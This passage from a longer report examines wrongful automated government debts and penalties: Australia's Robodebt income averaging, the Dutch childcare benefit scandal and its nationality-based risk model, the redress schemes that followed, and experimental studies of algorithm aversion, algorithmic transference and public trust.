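The Australian tax office records what people earn in a year, while Centrelink, the welfare agency, pays benefits according to what they earn each fortnight. Robodebt divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what people had reported.

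Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims unemployment benefit. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The table uses a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. These rates are invented, but the real ones work in a similar way.

| | Actual income | Benefit due | Averaged income | Benefit due on averaged income |
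|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$50 |
| 13 fortnights with work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$50 |

She was entitled to the A$500 she received in each fortnight without work. Her averaged income would have entitled her to only A$50, so the system calculated an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, which is 90 per cent of the benefit she rightly received. The tax office's figure was correct, as were the speeds recorded by England's motorway cameras. The error came from using an annual figure to estimate her income in each fortnight.

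Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but they are seldom out of work for half the year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the later official inquiry, points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The Australian tax year starts in July, so if a student graduates in November and starts a job in January, averaging spreads her new salary back over the months when she was studying.

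### Shifting the burden of proof

A mismatch between two sets of records is still a useful lead. Before Robodebt, officials who found one could investigate it, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, and if she didn't, the department treated her averaged income as her actual income and the difference as a debt. It looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. A casual worker might therefore need years-old payslips from a café that had since closed.

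The department could collect the money without her agreement by deducting it from later benefits, taking her tax refund or recovering it from her bank account. It got about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, nearly nine in ten of those it pursued, according to the Federal Court judgment on the latest compensation deal, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). A seized tax refund is therefore no evidence that the person owed the money, not even the weak evidence of guilt that paying a camera fine provides.

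All the debts that rested only on averaging were invalid, but some recipients really had been overpaid. When officials recalculated those recipients' debts properly, the amounts were at least as large as what the government had collected. Others, like the woman in the example, owed nothing. The court's totals combine the two groups, so they don't show how many people had not been overpaid.

### Ignored advice and unpublished rulings

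In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging people's income might not comply with the law, which referred to their actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 a document for ministers included the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

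These details come from the report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, which Beach quotes at length. The Commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejects that finding. He had earlier described himself as a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Commission thought such language encouraged officials to propose schemes to match.

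By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The Commission thought it was apparent at the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power.

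Recipients who appealed could win. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to "numerous" such rulings. But the tribunal's lower tier did not publish its welfare decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so each ruling helped one person and left the method in use. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court, the department recalculated it as zero before the court could rule. Justice Peek's complaint that South Australia's police tolerated occasional setbacks in court applies more to Robodebt than to the police.

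Baltimore stopped its cameras five months after The Baltimore Sun published its first findings, and Victoria switched off those on the Hume Freeway within a day. Robodebt probably lasted longer partly because the budget depended on the savings. The victims' reputation may also have mattered. Drivers who get a wrongful ticket are usually seen as ordinary people, whereas Australian ministers often mentioned honest reporting mistakes and welfare fraud together. Someone who had never claimed benefits could easily assume that those complaining had cheated. If so, a scheme can still seem legitimate to most voters while losing almost all legitimacy among the people it pursues. Nobody seems to have tested this with Robodebt, but it fits Helen Wells's finding that drivers care whether enforcement catches the "right" people.

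### Two settlements and a Royal Commission

Robodebt ended because of a lawsuit by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund had gone towards a debt. Victoria Legal Aid, which helped her sue, filed written arguments for her on 11 November 2019 (Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2019)). Later that month the government conceded that income averaging could not establish her debt and announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. The concession ended the unlawful practice but also avoided a trial, so ministers and officials did not have to explain in court what they had known.

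A class action began the same month. In November 2020 the government settled, agreeing to repay the A$751 million it had collected and pay another A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline from The Conversation. The A$112 million included legal costs, according to Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Divided among 381,000 people, the A$112 million came to less than A$300 each. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the deal in June 2021 and called the affair "a shameful chapter", The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* reported. He thought ministers and senior officials should have realised that many people on benefits don't earn a constant wage.

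A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints her preface. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Her July 2023 report made 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023)). She called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" but did not recommend a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex. She preferred raising benefits for everyone, SBS reported.

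The victims' lawyers had not seen many of these documents when they settled in 2021. The new evidence supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which here meant that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two victims applied to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. He did not rule that any official had committed misfeasance, but he thought the case was strong for the period after 2017.

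The second deal raised total compensation, apart from refunds, from A$112 million to A$587 million. The change of government probably helped. When announcing the deal, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of her opponents (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). But the extra money depended heavily on disclosure, because without the documents the victims would have had little basis for returning to court. The affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (The New Daily, *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026), which is more than the original package was supposed to save.

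Holding individuals to account has taken even longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people whom Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision. It published its report on them, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

### The Dutch fraud hunt

The Dutch scandal began with some real fraud. In 2013 Dutch media reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at local addresses and claim benefits. Politicians demanded a crackdown, and the tax authority, which also pays benefits, set up a team to investigate organisations it suspected of helping people cheat. When the authority suspected a childcare agency, it could stop the benefits of all the parents who used that agency before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong.

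Dutch benefits are particularly risky for honest families because the authority pays them as monthly advances and works out the final entitlement later. It still does this, according to the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). More than six million households receive some €22 billion a year this way.

Parents who claim childcare benefit must pay part of the bill themselves, and the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 per cent, or €10,800. The parents owe the other €1,200 but can prove payment of only €1,000. A proportionate calculation would allow 90 per cent of the remaining €11,800 and reclaim €180. The authority would have reclaimed all €10,800. If it also decided that parents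 had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused them a normal repayment plan.

Dutch parents were worse off than Australians in one respect, because their courts supported the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the rule until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had taken too long to change its view. A parent who appealed might therefore get a careful hearing and still lose the entire benefit. This complicates the theory of procedural justice, because a hearing does little good if the judge believes the law leaves no room for a fair result.

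### The risk-scoring model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority also used a model to score benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

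Human review failed here for much the same reason as in New York, where the reviewers who approved tickets for legally parked cars seem to have lacked the right information. The Dutch officials had no explanation of the risk score. An official who knows only that a file was marked high risk may well look harder for mistakes and find some, since many families make small ones.

The model made some people more likely to be checked, partly because of their nationality, and the recovery rule determined how much they had to repay if they failed. Under the same rule, the authority would still have ruined families even with a fair model, though it would have spread the damage more evenly. If the rule had been proportionate, the biased model would still have discriminated against foreigners, but the typical demand would have been for €180. Many of the victims came to the authority's attention through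 investigations of childcare agencies, so the model can't explain the whole scandal. News stories about a "racist algorithm" are right about the discrimination but tend to leave out the legal rule.

### Inquiry and resignation

As in Australia, insiders and watchdogs gave early warnings. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for treating 232 families disproportionately harshly. The same year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly in that case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, which became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of compensating the victims.

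In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers and officials, as well as parliament for the harsh law and the courts for upholding it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Bill Shorten, an Australian opposition politician who had campaigned against Robodebt, contrasted the resignation with the response of Morrison's government, which had not sanctioned any minister (Shorten (2021)).

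The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the next Dutch election was only two months away, the cabinet stayed on as a caretaker government, and Rutte's party again won the most seats. Rutte remained prime minister until 2024.

### Thirty thousand euros each, and then an assessment

Just after the parliamentary report, the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, regardless of their losses. A quick first test would identify victims, and anyone who might deserve more would then get a full assessment. A flat sum is a sensible response to slow bureaucracy, because the state can pay people without first calculating their losses. But it still has to decide who is a victim, and that decision matters more when the payment is larger.

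The state made errors in both directions when it made that decision. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), Palmen's written answers to the lower house of parliament. The quick first test had missed 14,805 of them, about a third, who were recognised only in the full assessment and had to wait for money that others received early.

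The newspaper NRC reported the opposite error in June 2026. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told it that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the report. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. If the estimate of 20,000 is right, nearly half of the recognised victims did not meet the legal definition. The estimate comes from insiders, not an audit, but NRC also saw internal emails and memos showing that senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings and that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

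The ministry is not asking for the money back. Demanding €30,000 from families because the state had misjudged their paperwork would repeat the original scandal. A mistaken payment does much less harm than a mistaken debt, so a compensation scheme should tolerate more errors in the claimant's favour. But even a generous scheme can hurt people if they all have to wait in the same queue.

The full assessments took until December 2025. About 60 per cent of recognised victims received exactly €30,000, the guaranteed minimum, and the average was about €40,400. Those among the 60 per cent who had already received the flat payment got no more money after years of assessment, though parents needed the assessment before they could claim for further damage.

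By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the agency running the scheme 17,937 times to decide a case by a set deadline, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times, or almost four times in five. It also had 8,703 objections outstanding. The law allows 12 weeks to decide an objection that goes to an advisory committee, with a possible six-week extension, but the committee's part alone took 21 weeks on average.

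By the end of 2025, the operation had spent about €6.9 billion of its €11.3 billion budget. Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent went on the flat payments and the full assessments. The rest went on expenses such as clearing victims' debts, supporting families and running the operation. The budget equals about €258,000 per recognised victim, more than six times the average award, although it also covers children and former partners.

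### Slow redress as a second injury

Redress can hurt victims a second time when it takes years and makes them prove their case again. Palmen concedes that the process has already taken "much too long" for many victims, Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported. Her target was to make every victim with further damage an offer by the end of 2027. SGH, a private foundation that handles most of these claims, was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675. At that rate it would complete about 4,500 claims in the remaining 15 months, instead of the roughly 10,000 needed. By October Palmen expected to miss the target, and put the cost of a year's delay at around €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

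The number of claims may also grow. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim and could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm them (van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*). Eight days later, members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Other families will probably cite it, though courts might treat their cases differently.

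Australia's second settlement is simpler and pays far less. Victims who had money taken for a debt they didn't owe can accept a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the claim caused them some loss. Anyone who wants more must submit evidence. The scheme caps compensation at A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for other distress, but some types of damage have no cap.

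The simplicity also has drawbacks. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told victims that anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would receive nothing, though the court later accepted registrations until 15 May. The notices came from Services Australia, the successor to the department that had sent the debt letters (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). People who had once received an official letter telling them to respond or lose money therefore received another. An objector told the court that many victims were vulnerable people who might not realise they had to register, since nobody had needed to for the first settlement.

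Another objector complained about the evidence victims must supply for larger payments, because many had been too poor to see a doctor at the time. Beach approved the rules anyway, reasoning that the money is finite and that people with weaker evidence can take the fixed payment. That is a fair defence, but the rules again place the burden of proof on victims, which did so much damage in Robodebt itself. The Dutch state accepted late claims more readily. After its deadline for extra damages passed on 31 March 2026, another 286 parents applied within two months, and the Ministerie van Financiën promised to consider each parent's circumstances before rejecting a claim.

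A single payment is quick but too small for the people who lost most, while assessing each case takes years, and neither country has escaped this trade-off. The Dutch approach of paying a flat sum first and assessing later, which should have combined the advantages of both, went wrong partly because the flat payment was large enough to attract many claims. The state then assessed nearly 70,000 parents in full. In Australia, Gordon Legal, the law firm that administers the settlement, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, about seven years after Robodebt ended, and to start on the individual ones in mid-2028.

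### Did people's trust fall, and has it recovered?

The Australian government's Survey of Trust in Australian Public Services began only in 2019, when Robodebt was almost over, so it can't show whether trust fell from its level before 2015. About six in ten people said they trusted public services in both 2022 and 2023, so trust hardly changed over the period of the Royal Commission's widely reported hearings. The revelations may have done little damage, or most people may already have formed a view. The victims, fewer than one adult in 40, may also have been too few to affect the average.

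Suppose that 2 per cent of adults were victims, and that 60 per cent of those victims trusted public services before the scandal. If all of them lost that trust, the national figure would fall by 1.2 points, which an ordinary survey could easily miss. A national average can show whether a scandal changed the minds of people who were not its victims, but it is almost useless for measuring its effect on the victims' trust.

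Statistics Netherlands has surveyed trust in institutions since 2012, before the Dutch scandal became public. Trust in the lower house of parliament roughly halved between 2020 and 2022. The cabinet resigned in the middle of that period, but the fall has other possible explanations. Trust was unusually high in 2020 because people rallied behind the government early in the pandemic. Arguments over lockdowns, a record nine months of coalition talks and sharply rising energy prices followed. Comparing 2020 with 2022 therefore doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the childcare scandal.

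The Dutch election of March 2021 also makes it unlikely that the scandal turned most voters against the people in charge. A voter might have condemned the scandal but cared more about the pandemic, and voting for a party isn't the same as trusting the tax authority. The Australian coalition that introduced Robodebt likewise won re-election in May 2019, more than two years after the first wave of complaints, and lost only in 2022. These results suggest that a government can severely harm a minority without losing the majority's support.

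There is less evidence about the trust of the victims, which matters most here. The Dutch operation aims to acknowledge the injustice and help families move past it, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Yet when members of parliament asked how many people it had helped enough to get on with their lives, Palmen replied that there was no quantitative answer. The ministry monitors satisfaction only among parents who use its own online claims service, and they may be the parents who distrust the ministry least.

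Victims' behaviour offers some clues about trust. About 125,000 people registered for Australia's second settlement, at most 29 per cent of the 433,000 from whom the government had claimed money. Some of the others may not have trusted another letter from the same agency, but some probably never saw it, had moved on, or thought A$1,750 wasn't worth the trouble. By March 2026, 467 people had objected to the settlement, or 0.4 per cent of those registered by then. That is weak evidence of satisfaction, since people who have given up on the government are unlikely to write to a court about the details.

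The Dutch claims for further damage are a better test, because parents choose between two routes that follow the same principles. They can enter their losses themselves on the ministry's website and expect an offer after about a month. SGH, which Princess Laurentien founded, takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions, but it listens to parents' stories and works out the damage from them. Four out of five parents choose SGH, though the ministry had hoped that more would take the quicker route.

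Most victims who can choose accept a longer wait to tell their story to someone outside the government. This is what one would expect from people who want to be heard, as Wells's drivers did, and who would rather not deal with the ministry that wronged them. But parents may also choose SGH because they expect more money or follow their lawyers' advice, and the website was not open to all of them at first. Their choice complicates the case for speed, although delay clearly harms many victims. Experiments on compensation can hardly reproduce this choice, because their participants have not spent ten years in debt.

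## Experiments on how distrust spreads after a machine's error

Nobody in Baltimore, Victoria or England measured public opinion in a way that could isolate the effect of a wrongful fine. Psychologists and political scientists can come closer by telling some people in an experiment about a machine's mistake and others about the same mistake made by a person. For a camera programme, their results bear on the risk that people will lose trust in a machine sooner than in a police officer, and the risk that they will start to doubt machines that had nothing to do with the error.

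### Giving up on an algorithm

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer. Participants used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. At the end, participants could earn a dollar for each of ten predictions within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose in advance whether to use the model's predictions or their own for all ten.

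Before choosing, a quarter of the participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Another quarter made 15 predictions themselves, a third quarter did both, and the rest chose without any trial. In the group that did both, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27.

People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People's confidence in their own predictions fell from 2.70 to 2.47 when they had seen themselves make mistakes, but that drop could be due to chance.

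Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for this reluctance to replace a human forecaster with a better algorithm. Their four further experiments brought the total number of participants to 2,367. Of the 741 who saw both the model and a person make predictions, 83 per cent saw the model do better, yet this group was less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its predictions. In a different task, ranking American states by their number of air passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's predictions still made people less likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when the choice was between the model and a stranger's predictions, so vanity isn't the whole explanation.

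Some similar studies had shown weaker results, so the researchers repeated the air-passenger experiment with 1,036 people and found the effect again. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews later work, including a 2017 study by Prahl and Van Swol in which bad advice also reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than on a person. It also cites a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues in which an algorithm that could learn was an exception. People often don't object to algorithms until they see one fail, and some studies find that they prefer algorithms for numerical estimates.

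Dropping the model was a mistake in these experiments. In the admissions task, the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 from their own predictions. Baltimore's drivers, by contrast, reasonably lost faith in cameras that were much less accurate than the city had claimed. They also couldn't choose an officer instead. A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Being able to modify it gives them a small amount of what procedural justice researchers call decision control, which drivers don't have over a camera.

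### From one state's algorithm to another's

A driver who hears about a faulty speed camera might also come to doubt phone-detection cameras or welfare software. Longoni and colleagues tested this kind of spread in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They use the term algorithmic transference for people's tendency to generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people.

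One study used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly home care was cut from 56 hours to 32. The case apparently involved the Arkansas home-care system that Calo and Citron described. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The other half read that a person had made the cut, then rated how likely a person in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. Neither group had read about any failure in Kentucky.

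The other studies followed the same pattern with different services. The table gives the average ratings in eight of them, on a scale from 1 (failure unlikely) to 7 (failure likely).

| Service in the story | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security | 300, national sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
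| Unemployment fraud checks | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefit | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Disability benefit | 299, national sample | 5.32 | 4.77 |
| Benefits for poor families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| Child abuse monitoring | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 |

The gap is consistently between half a point and a point. In the first three studies it is about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would be more pessimistic than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60 per cent of the time. But the ratings for another person are all above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people also expected human officials to fail.

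The comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the stories had one person calculating everyone's unemployment benefit, but a state employs an office of people who share a manual and a manager. Readers might generalise more from a badly run office than from one incompetent clerk. Also, every group in the studies read about a failure. People may already have thought algorithms more likely than humans to get benefits wrong, in which case part of the gap would not come from distrust spreading.

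Longoni and colleagues tried to address that second problem in the study of 502 people by telling everyone that between 35 and 40 per cent of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained, which partly addresses the problem, though readers could still have believed that algorithms do worse than the average.

### Why people think algorithms are alike

Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on research on social groups. People tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. If they regard algorithms as such a group, they will generalize more readily from one bad algorithm to others than from one bad official to other officials.

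In the unemployment benefit study, participants rated how much the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of work across the country resembled one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. Knowing more about AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference. However, participants rated similarity only after predicting another failure, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify that prediction.

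Another study gives better evidence because the researchers changed people's beliefs about how similar algorithms are, instead of just measuring those beliefs. They gave 403 people a story about wrong benefit calculations in Michigan, then asked about Arkansas. Some also read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. Without this addition, people rated the likelihood of failure in Arkansas at 5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, no longer significantly different. If people simply disliked algorithms, or held them to a higher standard, the extra information should not have closed the gap. But the added text came close to telling people not to generalise, and a real agency's press release would have to compete with other news.

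The agency would also have to be telling the truth. Longoni and colleagues think people are probably not justified in generalising, since agencies buy or build their systems separately. Traffic cameras are often much more alike. An English driver who heard about the fault on the M5 would have been right to doubt the cameras on other motorways.

Queensland's error over penalty points is a better example of distrust spreading without good reason. Some journalists blamed the error on AI, though the case doesn't show how many drivers did the same.

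How an agency describes the source of an error may matter too. In a study of 299 people, Longoni and colleagues compared failures by an algorithm, a person and a brand. Participants expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). They mostly assumed that human decisions lay behind the brand's failure. This suggests that a city does less damage to its other programmes if it names the contractor that made the error than if it blames "the algorithm". Naming the contractor would also be more informative, as long as the city admits its own part.

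Not everyone generalises in this way. Among 400 people who rated their discomfort with new technology on a five-point scale, the gap between algorithms and people was statistically significant only for those scoring above 3.17 (the average was 3.41), so the effect may come mostly from people who were already uneasy about technology.

### Adding a person to the next algorithm

In another study, 304 people read about wrong disability benefit decisions in Michigan and then about plans in Ohio. When an algorithm had made the errors in Michigan and Ohio would also rely on one, they rated the likelihood of error in Ohio at 5.39. The rating was 4.30 when Ohio's algorithm would make only an initial calculation and a person would make the final decision. That was no higher than the 4.60 from people who read that humans had made the errors in Michigan and would make the decisions in Ohio.

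This result may not apply to every agency that promises human review. The researchers described only the Ohio system as supervised. Michigan's had failed without a person in charge, so readers could reasonably think that Ohio had fixed what went wrong. In Baltimore and New York, people were already checking the cameras' output when the errors got through, so a promise of human review would offer drivers there nothing new. The researchers also used a flattering description, saying that the algorithm would "enhance and augment" what people can do, whereas Baltimore's police officers played a much more modest role.

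### Applying for benefits, and trusting the police

Spreading distrust also matters to welfare agencies because people who expect a wrong decision may not apply for money they are entitled to. In three of the studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the service in their own state if they needed it, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). Readers of the algorithm story were less willing than readers of the human story to apply for disability benefit (3.15 against 2.63), benefits for poor families (3.97 against 2.93) and consumer protection (4.36 against 3.56).

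In the researchers' analysis, expecting another failure explains only part of this reluctance, about a quarter of the gap for disability benefit and consumer protection and 30 per cent for family benefits. The rest may reflect a dislike of having an algorithm decide one's case at all, which people could feel without any scandal. For disability benefit, the average answer was still on the "likely" side after people had read about the algorithm's failure. People who can't pay the rent may be more willing to apply than these participants, or much less willing if they have been through something like Robodebt.

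The study of child abuse monitoring found the largest effect on trust. Two hundred people read that a system used by police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had failed, then rated their trust in a police department in Rhode Island. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the failure was an algorithm's and Rhode Island also used an algorithm, compared with 4.02 when humans did the work in both places. Longoni and colleagues present this as harm to trust in government, but the question was about trust in one department if it used an algorithm. Respondents might have trusted the same department more if it had dropped the software.

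### Less outrage, but no less blame for officials

People can expect an algorithm to fail again without being angry at it. Longoni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bigman and colleagues in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. They also cite research showing that customers forgive a company more readily when an algorithm caused the harm, apparently because they hold the algorithm less responsible.

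These findings are compatible with algorithmic transference, because people can expect a machine to fail again without feeling outrage, which is a judgment about what somebody did. For example, many people will take the stairs the day after a lift gets stuck, even though they aren't morally outraged at the lift. A machine's error mostly weakens people's belief in an agency's competence, while a prejudiced official's decision also weakens their belief in its good intentions.

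If people are less angry at machines, officials might escape blame by following one. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this with two samples, of 923 and 1,842 American adults. In every version of the story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone, follows an algorithm that recommended probation, or overrules one that recommended prison. In other versions, the advice comes from a probation officer, or from both the officer and an algorithm.

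Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm about 9 per cent more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had overruled it about 6 per cent more. They also blamed the algorithm that had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. The differences were small and didn't recur in a third sample, so using an algorithm probably hardly changed how much people blamed the judge. Ozer and colleagues found some evidence that people blamed a judge more if they thought he had given up his own judgment to the algorithm.

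The public doesn't seem to blame officials less for a mistake when an algorithm recommended the decision, but officials may believe it does. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. Albright suspects that judges expect to take less of the blame if things go wrong after such a recommendation.

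This suggests that a transport department won't do much to protect the people in charge by calling an error a computer glitch. But the judge in the story lets a dangerous driver go, whereas a faulty camera punishes an innocent one. He also has far more discretion than a police officer who approves a thousand tickets a day.

### What people object to, and whom they trust

In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) compared three faults an automated system can have besides inaccuracy. They gave 1,460 American adults a short description of an algorithm that either assessed a child's risk of abuse or helped decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Some descriptions added that the algorithm was biased, that officials couldn't see how it reached its results, or that it reduced contact with a human official.

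Bias lowered trust and people's ratings of service quality the most, by 1.3 and 1.6 points on scales from −10 to 10, or about a third of a standard deviation. The lack of transparency lowered them by 0.8 and 1.1 points. The loss of human contact lowered them by 0.4 and 0.7 points, which may have been due to chance. Liberals and conservatives ranked the three faults in the same order, although conservatives generally viewed the algorithms more favorably.

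This ranking is surprising, because the English drivers Helen Wells studied badly missed having somebody to talk to. But they were thinking about their own speeding, while most of these respondents were judging a system that dealt with other people's children or with defendants, and it is easier to do without a sympathetic official when someone else needs the sympathy. The importance of bias fits better with the Australian surveys, where neutrality was the quality of cameras most closely related to how young drivers behaved. Schiff and colleagues did not include a description of an algorithm that was simply wrong, so we can't tell from their ranking where a camera that misreads speeds would fall.

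*Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) reports a German survey of 2,661 people about software that predicts either burglaries or skin cancer. The survey randomly varied how well the software worked, showing people examples that caught either 5 to 15 per cent of cases or 85 to 95 per cent. This barely affected support. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.60 for the poor burglary software and 0.63 for the good one. For skin cancer it was 0.64 and 0.66.

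Support for the software was much more closely related to people's trust in the institutions that would use it, such as the police or hospitals, and to their concern about security or health, than to how well it performed. The researchers randomised only the performance, so the link with trust is a correlation and does not show that a good reputation would protect an agency that used bad software. People who are generally trusting may give favourable answers to both questions. Each respondent also saw only good or only bad software, with nothing to prompt a comparison, and many rushed through the introduction.

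A more basic problem with applying these results to wrongful penalties is that the percentages were the share of real burglaries or cancers that the software caught. They did not measure how often it raised a false alarm, which is what a wrongful fine is. Drivers may well forgive a camera that misses nine speeding cars in ten (Victoria's cameras missed many in 2005) and still be furious at one that fines a stationary car.

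In the United States, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, found further evidence that it matters who uses the system. They gave 4,200 adults varying descriptions of police AI. Respondents clearly preferred its use by a local sheriff to its use by the FBI, but whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it properly made no difference to them. People may not care about an agency's competence until something goes wrong, which is worrying because the Baltimore council's inquiry blamed the failure there mainly on inexperience.

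*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a UK experiment on how people respond to learning about AI's drawbacks. Its 1,198 participants each read about tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. For each, they read either how officials do the work now or how AI could do it, with its benefits. Some versions added a paragraph about the risk that the state would come to depend on the AI, that nobody could see how it decided, or that people might not be able to challenge its decisions.

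Reading only about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel that they were losing control over decisions that affect them. Reading about any of the risks lowered trust below the level for human officials. On a scale from 1 to 7, the feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 with human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43. At least 65 per cent of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

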